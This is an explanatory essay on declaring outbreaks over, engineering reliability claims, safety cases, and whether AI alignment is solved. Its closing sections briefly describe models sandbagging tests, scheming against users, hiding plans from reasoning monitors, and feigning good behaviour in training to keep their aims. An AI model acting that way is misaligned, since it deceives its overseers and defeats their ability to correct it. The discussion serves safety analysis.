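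| Outbreak | Model | Share of cases reported | Accepted risk | Earliest end | Actual declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likati, 2017 | Hart and colleagues | all | 1% | 20 June | 2 July |
| Équateur, 2020 | Hart and colleagues | all | 1% | 26 October | 18 November |
| Équateur, 2018 | Ogi-Gittins and colleagues | all | 5% | 23 July | 24 July |
| Équateur, 2018 | Ogi-Gittins and colleagues | 80% | 5% | 6 August | 24 July |
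| Équateur, 2018 | Ogi-Gittins and colleagues | 50% | 5% | 27 August | 24 July |
| Équateur, 2018 | Plank and colleagues | 80–100% | 5% | 22–30 July | 24 July |

In the Ogi-Gittins model, health authorities that miss half the cases must wait five weeks longer before declaring an epidemic over. Plank and colleagues found a smaller effect in New Zealand's first Covid-19 outbreak. The probability of no future infections reached 95 per cent between 1 and 6 June 2020, whether they assumed that 40 per cent or 100 per cent of infections were detected. The government declared the virus eliminated on 8 June. A generation of Covid-19 takes about five days, compared with fifteen for Ebola, so a few extra days of waiting give investigators more chances to notice a missed chain of transmission.

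Both 2025 papers also account for the effects of a declaration. Once the response team leaves, the virus may spread as easily as it did before the team came. Ogi-Gittins and colleagues estimated that each patient in Équateur infected about 2.8 others before the team arrived, and used that figure to calculate the risk of withdrawing the team. Hart and colleagues used 0.95 throughout. Using the lower figure gives the risk if precautions continue, and underestimates it if the declaration ends them.

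### Uganda's two declarations in 2026

In July 2026 Uganda's health ministry applied a more flexible rule. The country's Ebola outbreak had begun in May with travellers from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, who made up 15 of its 20 confirmed patients. On 28 July health minister Chris Baryomunsi announced that "Uganda is Ebola-free". According to allAfrica's *Uganda Declares End of 2026 Ebola Outbreak* (2026), the 42-day count had started on 16 June, when the last patient infected inside the country left hospital. During that count, on 22 June, Uganda confirmed another case in a Congolese national, as allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026) reported at the time.

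The ministry left that patient out of its count because the infection came from abroad. WHO started a new 42-day count on 16 July, when the last imported patient went home. A ministry spokesman called this wait "a formality" in Pulse Uganda's *Uganda Ebola-free at last* (2026). WHO confirmed the end of the epidemic on 27 August.

Musoke (2026) sets out the ministry's argument in *Uganda Finally Gets Ebola Clearance From Who*. The ministry thought a fixed interval was unnecessary because it knew where the infections had come from, had reconstructed who infected whom and had followed more than 800 contacts. This was reasonable, and the work on Likati gives it some support, since good contact tracing makes it easier to justify declaring an outbreak over early. The ministry was also right that the outbreak was over, as no new case followed. But an imported patient can infect people as easily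 as a local one, and on 28 July only 12 days had passed since the last one left hospital. The ministry could defensibly claim that local transmission had stopped, but it was premature to claim that the whole outbreak had passed the 42-day test.

### Setting the threshold by the cost of each error

Governments have to judge how much risk to accept, because no model can settle that for them. The 95 per cent threshold in several of these papers is a convention, and Plank and colleagues call it arbitrary. As with announcing the end of a war, the right threshold depends on how much harm would come from declaring the end too early or too late. Ebola controls are expensive and take health workers away from other diseases, while a false declaration can let a deadly virus spread before anyone notices.

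Unlike a leader who must decide today whether to speak, a health authority can wait three more weeks and check again. Suppose a false declaration would do 20 times as much harm as three more weeks of controls. In the simple example with 80 per cent detection, the risk of hidden transmission after 42 days without a detected case is 3.8 per cent. Another three weeks would have an 80 per cent chance of exposing any hidden transmission, so waiting has about a 3 per cent chance of preventing a false declaration. The expected benefit of waiting is therefore about 0.6 times the harm of the extra controls, so the authority should declare the outbreak over.

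With 40 per cent detection, the expected benefit of waiting after 42 days is 0.26 × 0.4 × 20, or about 2.1, so the authority should keep waiting. The benefit doesn't fall below the cost until day 84, when the risk is still 11 per cent. Poor surveillance therefore justifies both a longer wait and a higher remaining risk, because each extra week is less likely to reveal any remaining cases. Spending money on finding cases would often be better than waiting.

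When 80 per cent of cases are detected, 42 days is the right wait if falsely declaring the epidemic over is between about 8 and 32 times as harmful as three more weeks of controls. Plank and colleagues point out that this ratio should be higher for a disease in which a few patients cause most infections. Outbreaks of such a disease are more likely to die out, but those that don't can grow very quickly.

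Authorities can also make a false declaration less harmful. Bradbury and colleagues suggest declaring an initial end at one threshold and removing surveillance only at a higher one. WHO did something similar in Liberia, following each declaration with 90 days of heightened surveillance, and its later guidance asks for at least six months. The June 2015 flare-up stopped at six cases, and the 2016 one involved the woman and her two children. Both were small compared with the hundreds of cases a week in 2014, and keeping the whole country under emergency measures to avoid a false declaration might have done more harm.

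### Smallpox, measles and claims that expire

Smallpox is the strongest example of a disease that was declared eradicated and has not returned. The last person to catch it naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, in October 1977. WHO then required two years without a natural case, while health workers kept searching and international commissions checked the records of formerly infected countries. In 1978 WHO offered a $1,000 reward for reporting a confirmed case. A commission certified eradication in December 1979, and the World Health Assembly declared it in May 1980.

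A generation of smallpox takes about three weeks, so two years contain about 35 generations. Even if searchers had only a 20 per cent chance of detecting each one, and each miss was independent, the probability of missing all 35 would be 0.8³⁵, or about 1 in 2,500. Smallpox was also unusually easy to declare over because it caused a visible rash, had no animal host and did not persist in survivors. By contrast, Ebola probably persists in both bats and some people, as Daniel Bausch, a WHO physician, told Scientific American in 2016. The smallpox virus still exists in laboratories, and an escape in Birmingham, England, killed a medical photographer, Janet Parker, in 1978. The commission still counted its two years from 1977, because the question was whether the disease was spreading naturally.

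Measles elimination applies to one country or region rather than the world. CBS News' *Americas at risk of losing measles elimination status, U.N. agency warns* explains that a country achieves elimination by going at least 12 months without endemic spread, meaning continuous transmission within its borders. A country can keep the status despite imported cases and short outbreaks, but loses it if a chain of transmission lasts a year.

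The United States achieved measles elimination in 2000 and lost the status on 17 November 2026, along with Mexico and Bolivia. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's branch for the Americas, made the decision. The United States had 5,412 confirmed cases in 2026 by 12 November, according to CNA's *US loses measles elimination status after nearly three decades* (2026). The loss doesn't make the claim of 2000 premature, because that claim reported a year without endemic spread and stayed true for a quarter of a century. Protection then weakened as the share of American kindergarten children with the measles vaccine fell from 95.2 per cent in 2019–2020 to 92.4 per cent in 2025–2026. PAHO recommends at least 95 per cent in every community.

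The United States officially kept its measles-free status for ten months after the facts no longer supported it. PAHO dated the American outbreak from 20 January 2025, so the chain of transmission had lasted a year by 20 January 2026, as The Rio Times' *US and Mexico Lose Measles-Free Status* (2026) points out. On 16 January 2026, PAHO invited the United States and Mexico to a review in April (PAHO's *Measles elimination status in the United States and Mexico* (2026)), but its expert commission did not reach its finding until November.

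Regaining measles elimination status takes at least as long as losing it. The Americas became free of endemic measles in 2016, regained that status in 2024 after stopping outbreaks in Venezuela and Brazil, and lost it again in November 2025, according to Texas Border Business' *United States and Mexico Lose Measles Elimination Status Amid Continued Outbreaks* (2026). The 2025 loss followed a year of continuous spread in Canada (PAHO, 2025). Canada declared its outbreak over on 19 October 2026, but it must show 12 months without transmission before PAHO will restore its elimination status.

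## How do engineers show that a hazard has been dealt with, and how have such claims failed?

Engineers, like health authorities, often treat a period without accidents as evidence that a danger has passed, whether they count it in flights, hours or years. But the record may be too short to show much, or come from milder conditions than the system will face later. Both problems affected the American Space Shuttle.

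### Four test flights

On 4 July 1982 the Shuttle Columbia landed in California after its fourth mission. President Reagan announced that from the next flight the Shuttles would be "fully operational, ready to provide economical and routine access to space". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives two reasons for declaring the Shuttle operational so early. NASA wanted quick approval of a space station, which would not move forward while the Shuttle still counted as developmental. Europe's Ariane rocket had also begun to compete for commercial satellites. To win those customers, NASA charged $42 million a launch, less than a third of the actual cost.

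NASA cut its planned orbital test flights from six to four, and met 95 per cent of its test objectives on them. By "operational" it meant that payloads would now take priority over testing the spacecraft. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *Report to the President* (1986) notes that critics disliked the word because it wrongly suggested an airline-like routine. The announcement, in NASA's sense, was a decision about priorities and so couldn't be false, but Reagan's promise of "routine" access was a forecast, and it failed well before any accident. NASA had once expected to prepare a returned Shuttle for its next flight in ten working days, but by the end of 1985 the work took 67 days on average. The fleet flew nine missions in 1985, its busiest year until then, although NASA had justified the programme on the basis of 50 a year.

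On 28 January 1986 the Shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on the programme's 25th mission, killing its crew of seven. A joint in one of the solid-fuel booster rockets had failed. The commission that investigated the accident found that the engineers responsible did not understand the joint's design well and had not tested it adequately. Hot gas had damaged one of the joint's rubber seals as early as the second test flight. As the flights continued, managers increasingly accepted parts that performed below specification, on the grounds that earlier missions had succeeded, although the seal damage on some of those missions was a warning.

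### What a run of successes can show

Suppose every flight has the same unknown probability *p* of ending in disaster, and that flights are independent. The chance of *n* safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After *n* flights without a loss, the 95% upper bound on the loss rate per flight is the rate at which such a run would happen one time in twenty. For large *n*, this bound is about 3/*n*.

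| Safe flights in a row | When the Shuttle achieved this | Upper bound on the loss rate | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | July 1982 | 53% | 75% |
| 24 | before Challenger's last flight | 12% | 12.5% |
| 87 | between the Challenger and Columbia accidents | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 300 | never | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | never | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The bound is the highest loss rate that four flights could not rule out, not an estimate of the likely rate. Nobody in 1982 thought that half of all Shuttle flights would end in disaster, but the reasons for rejecting that rate came from engineering analysis and ground tests.

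The programme lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or 1.5 per cent, before it ended in 2011. If that was the true risk all along, the chance that the first four flights would all be safe was 94 per cent, and the chance for the first 24 was 70 per cent. The clean record before Challenger was therefore likely even for a vehicle this dangerous. Showing by flight alone that the risk was below one in a thousand would have taken about 3,000 safe flights, or more than 300 years at nine a year.

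The calculation also assumes that the next flight will be like the earlier ones. Challenger took off in air about 8°C colder than at any previous launch, and cold stiffens rubber seals. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters had argued against it. The 24 earlier flights were even weaker evidence that a launch in that cold would be safe than the 12 per cent bound suggests.

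NASA redesigned the joint, and it did not fail on any of the 110 flights that followed Challenger, but this did not show that the Shuttle as a whole was safe. On 1 February 2003 Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven astronauts, because foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing at launch. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, and managers had again taken the safe landings as reassurance. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that all human spaceflight should still count as a developmental activity.

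### Why testing can't show a risk of one in a billion

Aviation authorities want failures that would bring down an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine, or 34 years on ten thousand machines running day and night. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA used similar arithmetic in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* to argue that no practical amount of testing could establish such low failure rates. Engineers also have to restart the count each time they repair the software after a failure, because the repair can introduce new faults.

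Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London reached the same conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They began by arguing that someone who has watched a system run for 1,000 hours without a failure, and knows nothing else about it, should give it only about an even chance of running for another 1,000 hours without one.

Engineers usually know more about a system than its test results, but then most of their confidence comes from what they knew before the test. Suppose that before the first flight an engineer thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a spacecraft's loss rate is one in a thousand flights and a 10 per cent chance that it is one in fifty. After 24 safe flights, Bayes' rule raises her confidence in the lower rate only to 93 per cent. She would need about 300 safe flights to be practically certain. Littlewood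 and Strigini showed that for rates near one in a billion, an assessor can end up convinced only if she was almost convinced before testing started, because any feasible test adds very little confidence.

That earlier confidence can come from experience with similar systems, from careful development or from backup systems. How much a backup helps depends on whether it fails independently of the main system. If a controller and its backup each fail once in 10,000 uses, and their failures are independent, both should fail together only once in 100 million uses. But if one in a hundred of the controller's failures also disables the backup, they fail together about once in a million uses, a hundred times as often. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program that students had written separately from the same requirements. The versions failed on the same inputs far more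 often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli argued that proving independence at very low failure rates would take as much testing as proving the reliability itself.

A mathematical proof covers every possible input, whereas testing covers only a sample. If engineers prove that a boiler's software always signals a valve to open when the measured pressure passes a set limit, they don't need a billion hours of testing to support that statement. But they haven't proved that the sensor measures the pressure correctly, that the valve isn't stuck, or that the limit is low enough. The remaining doubt is about these assumptions, some of which, like the sensor's accuracy, are much easier to test than the whole system.

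### A fix that held

Testing is also much more informative when engineers know how a design fails. In January 1954 a De Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its Comets. Engineers had not yet found the cause, so they made dozens of modifications to cover every possibility they could think of, including fire. Flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April another Comet broke up near Naples because of the same problem, killing 21.

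Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough then put a Comet's cabin in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside it to simulate flights. The cabin burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, including those the aircraft had already made. Repeated pressure changes had cracked the metal at the corner of an opening. Wreckage from the sea off Elba showed the same kind of failure.

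De Havilland had run a similar test, and its cabin section had survived more than 15,000 cycles. But the company had already used that section for a strength test at much higher pressure, which had stretched the metal around the windows and accidentally made the section more resistant to fatigue than the cabins passengers flew in. Two of those cabins had failed after 1,290 and 900 flights.

The company redesigned the cabin with thicker skin and rounder windows, and the Comet 4 entered service in October 1958. Airlines flew it until 1980. Several crashed, but none because its pressure cabin failed from fatigue. Unlike the March 1954 fix, which had been based on guesses about the cause, the redesign dealt with a cause that investigators had reproduced in a tank and matched to the wreckage. It solved only the problem of fatigue in this aircraft's cabin, and airlines could learn nothing from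 it about the Comet's other dangers.

### How a safety case works

Engineers who claim that a whole system is safe have to deal with many hazards at once. In several industries, they do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the idea to British disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988.

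Hawkins uses the example of an insulin pump. The main claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use". The engineers first have to define its terms. "Pump" means the device in a particular design document as shipped to wholesalers, "routine use" means use according to the guide, and "adequately safe" means that every risk is as low as reasonably practicable. They then divide the main claim into smaller ones about each listed hazard, such as dangerously low or high blood sugar and infection. They keep dividing these until they reach claims that a test result or an analysis can support directly.

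The engineers also have to explain why their evidence supports each claim. A laboratory test in which a thousand pumps never exceed the set dose supports a claim about hospitals only if the laboratory conditions are similar enough. A specific reason to doubt such an argument is called a defeater. It may count against the claim itself (a pump has already given a patient too much), the evidence (a technician misread the results) or the link between them (the laboratory used new batteries and hospitals often don't). The engineers must then refute the defeater, change the pump or weaken the claim.

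The hardest claim to support is that the list of hazards is complete. If nobody thought of a nurse loading the wrong drug into an infusion pump, every argument about the listed hazards could be sound and the pump could still kill someone. Tests check hazards that someone has already imagined, so to find the others, engineers have to rely on different people searching in different ways, and they can never be sure they have found everything.

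#### The Nimrod

The Royal Air Force's Nimrod, a patrol aircraft derived from the Comet, had a safety case that had been presented as complete. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and reached a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft with no fire suppression. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

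The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had done most of the work on the safety case between 2001 and 2004. According to the review's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the company left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot pipe, was in both groups. At meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished, and did not reveal how many hazards remained open. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of the reports. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team then dealt with the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".

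The safety case was meant to identify, assess and reduce the dangers, so by its own standard the claim that it was complete was premature. This could have been discovered before the fire, because the company's reports showed that hazards were still open. The engineers had listed the danger that proved fatal, but nobody had assessed it properly.

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because British Aerospace had fitted the permanent refuelling system only in about 1989 and the air force had begun using the aircraft much more heavily in the late 1990s. The fuel leaks common in the 1970s and 1980s were warnings, as was a hot-air duct that burst in another Nimrod in November 2004, but people got used to faults that had not yet killed anyone, as they had with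 the Shuttle's seals.

### Do safety cases encourage people to find what they want?

Leveson, by then a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known criticism of safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that people trying to show that a system is safe will notice evidence that it is and overlook the rest, a tendency called confirmation bias. A summary that appears to be hers, in a 2014 mailing-list discussion called *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, adds that reviewers have the same bias and recommends detailed rules based on past accidents instead of safety cases. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that writing a safety case free of this bias is "extremely difficult, or even impossible".

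Peter Wilkinson, who helped to build the safety case systems for offshore oil in Britain and Australia, replied in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He accepted that confirmation bias is a real danger and said this is why both countries rely on a regulator to challenge each case rigorously. He added that detailed rules also rest on an unproven claim, that anyone who follows them will be safe. Such rules work best for similar machines, such as a navy's submarines, but even oil platforms that look alike usually differ in design and equipment.

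Accident statistics don't show whether safety cases make an industry safer. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson objected that she gave no source. Even if she was right, offshore drilling was dangerous before safety cases were required, so the comparison would not show that they caused harm. But Wilkinson conceded that supporters also lack good evidence, because major disasters are rare and many other things affect them. The study he relied on, a 2003 literature review for the British safety regulator, found good support for the view that the requirement improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before. These findings are evidence of better analysis, but they don't show that disasters became less frequent. Habli, Alexander and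 Hawkins found the criticism about bias credible, but noted that it could apply to most other safety activities too.

The Nimrod example supports both Leveson and Wilkinson in part. The people who wrote and approved the safety case assumed the aircraft was safe, as Leveson would predict. There was also an independent adviser, so having a challenger on paper is not enough. But the adviser never read the reports, so the example is a poor test of what Wilkinson was defending. A reviewer who had read them and asked about the open hazards could have found hazard H73 without any special resistance to bias.

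Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases. In a speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he called them "invaluable" when people use them properly. He had recommended renaming them "risk cases", so that their writers would start from what could go wrong. Few people at the Nimrod's base had known its safety case existed, and he wanted the armed forces to write safety cases in-house, with the crews and mechanics who knew the aircraft.

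Hawkins proposes that each time engineers divide a safety claim into smaller ones, they look for reasons it might be false before putting more effort into defending it. An independent review follows, and operators then keep updating the safety case as the system changes. This should help with the common habit of writing a safety case after the design is finished, when admitting a problem is expensive, but it can't guarantee that engineers will look hard for problems in their own work.

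### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers and regulators are now adapting the method to frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. Testing alone is a poor basis for claims about these models, partly because so many people use them. Suppose a developer tries 10,000 harmful requests and the model refuses them all. Under the 3/*n* rule, the failure rate could still be three in 10,000. At that rate, if users made 100 million similar requests, the model would comply with about 30,000 of them. That figure holds only if users ask in the same ways as the testers did, but people who want to defeat a safeguard will look for ways the testers missed.

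*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines an argument that a model cannot help people carry out serious cyberattacks. The main claim, that deploying the model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", rested on two smaller ones: that the model would not help attackers with conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting, and that it posed no risk of new kinds of attack.

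As worded, the two claims don't clearly cover a model that starts a conventional attack on its own. The argument was designed to address misuse by people, so another part of a full safety case might deal with this possibility. But someone who read only the main claim would think the argument covered all cyber risk.

Barrett and colleagues then asked how confident anyone could be in the main claim. They took a small fragment of the argument with seven parts that all had to be true. If the parts are independent, their probabilities multiply, so 95 per cent confidence in the fragment requires about 99.3 per cent confidence in each part (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). With 95 per cent confidence in each part, confidence in the fragment falls to about 70 per cent. A full safety case has many more parts, and some are judgements about the future, for which 99.3 per cent confidence is very hard to justify.

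A developer can improve these numbers by supporting the same claim with two separate arguments. If each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, there is only a 1 per cent chance that both are. As with backup controllers, this works only if they don't share a mistake. Two sets of tests, for example, would both be misleading if the model deliberately did badly on them. A developer can also make a weaker claim, such as that the chance of an attack causing more than a given amount of damage is below some limit. That claim is easier to support and more useful to a regulator deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

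The numbers still depend on judgement. Barrett and colleagues suggest having several language models estimate, in the role of experts, the probability that each doubt is right. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but models with similar training could all make the same error. Barrett and colleagues' proposals for finding doubts are more useful. They provide a checklist of defeaters for arguments about cyber misuse and recommend that people outside the company look for flaws. Outside review is compatible with Haddon-Cave's wish to bring safety cases in-house if those who know the system best write the case and people with no stake in it challenge it. A developer would decide which doubts to investigate first by considering how likely each is to be right, how much it would damage the argument and how much work it would take to resolve.

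#### Do the people who decide understand the argument?

Nimrod officials approved reports they hadn't read carefully, and AI may make this easier. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that developers under time pressure can use AI to produce a convincing safety case that nobody really understands. A well-organised document is weaker evidence that developers have thought the problem through if a model can write one in minutes.

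Their remedy has two parts. The first is a written account of why the available understanding is good enough for the decision. To check whether the account is coherent only because it leaves things out, reviewers ask whether its writers excluded awkward facts, played down experts' dissent or drew the boundary of the system too narrowly. A reviewer who asked the first of these questions about the Nimrod safety case would have had good reason to ask about the open hazards.

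The second part is a personal statement by the decision-maker. She has to show that she can explain the argument, predict how it would change in new circumstances and challenge it. She also lists what she does not understand and says whether her decision depends on it. A manager may not need to know how a test works if only its result matters. If the decision depends on an assumption she can't assess, she must resolve the problem, justify relying on someone else's judgement or decline to decide.

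Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. They considered the danger of scheming, in which the agent secretly works against its users' wishes. Applying the method led them to change the system and the decision as well as the argument. They designed tests of the manager's understanding, but nobody took them, so the trial shows that the method is usable but not that it catches bad decisions. They also found that AI developers don't give their customers safety cases for the underlying models, so a robotics company can't check an important part of its own argument.

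#### When to reopen the case

A safety case describes a system at a particular time, so the people who write it should also state what would make them withdraw it. After the second Shuttle accident, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected NASA's renewed vigilance to fade, and it recommended recertifying the whole vehicle, down to its materials, before flying it beyond 2010. A fixed date suits a spacecraft whose parts wear out over years.

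An AI system can change much faster. In the robotics example, Barrett and colleagues considered what happens if the agent becomes more capable during the period that the safety claim covers. They also looked at the delay between detecting a problem and responding to it, and at code already inside customers' robots, which would remain there even if the agent were switched off. The safety case for such a system needs to be reopened after events such as a new version of the model, access to new tools or a test result that contradicts an assumption. An argument that a model is safe because it can't do something harmful needs to be reviewed earliest, since it fails as soon as the model gains that ability.

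## Has AI alignment been solved, and what would "solved" mean?

Claims that AI alignment has been solved, or soon will be, are much broader than a safety case, which covers one system in one stated use. An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers and users intend. People who disagree about whether the problem is nearly solved often mean different things by "solved". For example, someone may be right that today's chatbots mostly do what people want, but that doesn't mean alignment is solved if solving it requires being able to control far more capable systems.

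### Solving, handling and avoiding the problem

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines a solution to alignment in the first essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He starts from two goals that can conflict. One is to avoid a loss of control, in which AI systems seek power that neither their users nor their designers meant them to have, and become the dominant actors on the planet. The other is to gain access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, meaning AI vastly better than any human expert at almost every intellectual task.

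| Outcome | Loss of control? | Do superintelligent agents exist? | Can people safely use their main abilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing | Yes | – | – |
| Avoiding | No | No | – |
| Handling | No | Yes | No |
| Solving | No | Yes | Yes |

People would be handling the problem if, for example, they could trust a superintelligent agent with mathematics but nothing else. Avoiding the problem and handling it can both be good outcomes, because there may be other ways to get the benefits, such as narrower AI systems.

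By this definition, nobody has solved the alignment problem, because nobody has built a superintelligent agent. Carlsmith describes the present situation as avoiding the problem. A company that announced a solution today could only be predicting that its methods would work on such an agent.

Carlsmith's definition is also weaker than the ordinary meaning of "solved." It doesn't require methods that would work on the most capable AI possible, or that add so little overhead that a careful developer could keep up with a reckless one. It also doesn't require AI that shares all the values people would hold after ideal reflection, or even that people stay in control for the next few decades. One developer could solve the problem in his sense while a rival's rogue AI was already loose, so "solved" here is closer to the termination of a war than to its resolution. Carlsmith accepts this because the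 developer would then have safe, superintelligent help with whatever remained, even if the AI advised that going further would be unsafe.

### Is "solved" the wrong word?

*Why "Solving Alignment" Is Likely a Category Mistake*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nobody will ever publish the solution to alignment, just as nobody will publish the solution to geopolitical stability or a happy marriage. People disagree about whom an AI should be aligned with. Users may want harmful things, shareholders want profit, majorities can oppress minorities, and developers are a small and unrepresentative group. The AI, its users and their circumstances also keep changing, so keeping them aligned takes continual work, much as parents keep adjusting to a growing child. But parents start out smarter and more powerful than their children, and people would not have that advantage over a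 superintelligence.

One reader replied that a system good at this constant upkeep would deserve to be called the solution. A condition can need upkeep and still have a criterion, as measles elimination does. The United States truthfully claimed elimination in 2000 and lost the status in 2026, after vaccination rates fell. The essay's argument from change therefore counts against claims that alignment is solved permanently, which Carlsmith's definition does not require. It does not count against claims about a particular system and period.

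The disagreement about whom to align with is harder to resolve. Nate Soares argues in *A central AI alignment problem* that aiming a general AI at any target is harder than choosing the target. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied the problem since before modern language models. Even if he is right, someone still has to choose the target. Carlsmith accepts that a totalitarian regime could solve alignment, as he defines it, and then use its AI mainly for bad purposes.

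### OpenAI's four-year target

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), set the goal of solving the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years, or by July 2027. OpenAI added that it was optimistic that a concerted effort could solve the problem, so the announcement was a hedged forecast as well as a goal.

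It also said in a footnote that solving the problem would include producing evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community it was solved. This is better than letting the company judge its own success. But the footnote doesn't specify how many researchers would have to agree, and a bad argument can convince a whole field.

OpenAI also promised the effort 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never got close to that, according to six people familiar with its work. Managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. One of the six said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or very little until the last year. In May 2024 Sutskever left, Leike resigned within days, and OpenAI disbanded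 the team after ten months, reassigning its remaining members, about 25 people. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company later disbanded a seven-person "mission alignment" team too, but that team's job was to promote the company's stated mission.

OpenAI's own schedule is stronger evidence against the forecast than the end of the team, since other people could still solve the problem by July 2027. The 2023 plan was to first build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then use many copies of it to align superintelligence. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If that is roughly the researcher the 2023 plan described, OpenAI's target for the first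 step is now eight months after its original target for completing the whole plan.

### From "probably enough" to "no second chance"

None of the researchers in the main dispute says that alignment has been solved for superhuman systems. They make different forecasts from much the same evidence.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, argues that present tools will probably be enough to align AI. A language model learns what people consider good and bad from its initial training on a huge amount of human writing, so later training only has to steer it towards the good. Older theories predicted that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, would make it pursue badly chosen targets ruthlessly. He thinks more of this training has instead made models better at following their developers' intent. Researchers can read the models' written reasoning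 and have never found one plotting to take over the world, although present models are not clever enough to hide such plans. Each aligned model can also help to supervise the next.

Garriga-Alonso says he isn't fully certain, and he wants developers to keep watching for trouble. But he worries about declaring victory too late, because people who work on a problem have a reason to make it seem bigger. He wants other problems, such as animal suffering and the concentration of power, to get more attention. He acted on this view in December 2025 by quitting his job in AI safety, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*.

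Leike, who now leads alignment research at Anthropic, is also optimistic but thinks the endpoint is further away. In *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), published in January, he writes that early in 2025 he was worried enough about deceptive models to write an internal memo. Later models did much better in Anthropic's audits, and he now thinks the problem looks increasingly solvable. But he describes current work as alignment "on easy mode", because people can still understand what the models produce. When they no longer can, improving a model will be like raising its score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust.

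His plan is to let AI solve that harder problem. Researchers need only build a model that matches them at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. They could still check it because it would work at a human level in their own field. A reader of Leike's essay objected that science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes. Copies of one model would share its blind spots, so reviewing one another's work would add little, just as a backup controller adds little if it fails at the same time as the main one.

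Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who does alignment research at OpenAI, agrees in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) that more capable models have also been better aligned. But he argues that the improvement is too slow for the rising stakes. If models become a tenth as likely to make a serious error on each task, but people trust them with a hundred times as many tasks, there will be ten times as many serious errors, and each may do more harm. He doubts that alignment is missing just one clever idea, or that automated researchers can simply take over from here. He expects many rounds of experiments on honesty, monitoring and large groups of agents, while companies keep putting AI to riskier uses.

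In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, a colleague of Leike's, considers most current models "pretty well aligned". But he thinks the remaining work could be as hard as the Apollo moon programme, because researchers have not yet reached the difficult part. When people can check a model's work, they can find a fault, fix it and check again. Once the work is too complex for them to judge, they have to know that the model behaves well for the right reasons.

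In early 2024 he had listed three ways in which a model could come to have bad aims, each with his estimate of the chance that it would be catastrophic:

- The first round of training on text could produce them by itself (5–10 per cent, which he has since cut to 1–5).
- Reinforcement learning could bring out a harmful character that the model had learned to imitate (10–15 per cent).
- Training on long tasks, such as running a company, could reward gaining resources and power (20–25 per cent).

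If the three are independent, the chance that at least one is catastrophic was 32 to 43 per cent in 2024, and the cut lowers it only to between 29 and 39 per cent. The good news from those two years mostly concerned the risk he had always considered smallest. The third worries him most because developers have done little of that training so far. An agent with long-term aims of its own would have reason to behave well during training so that nobody changed those aims.

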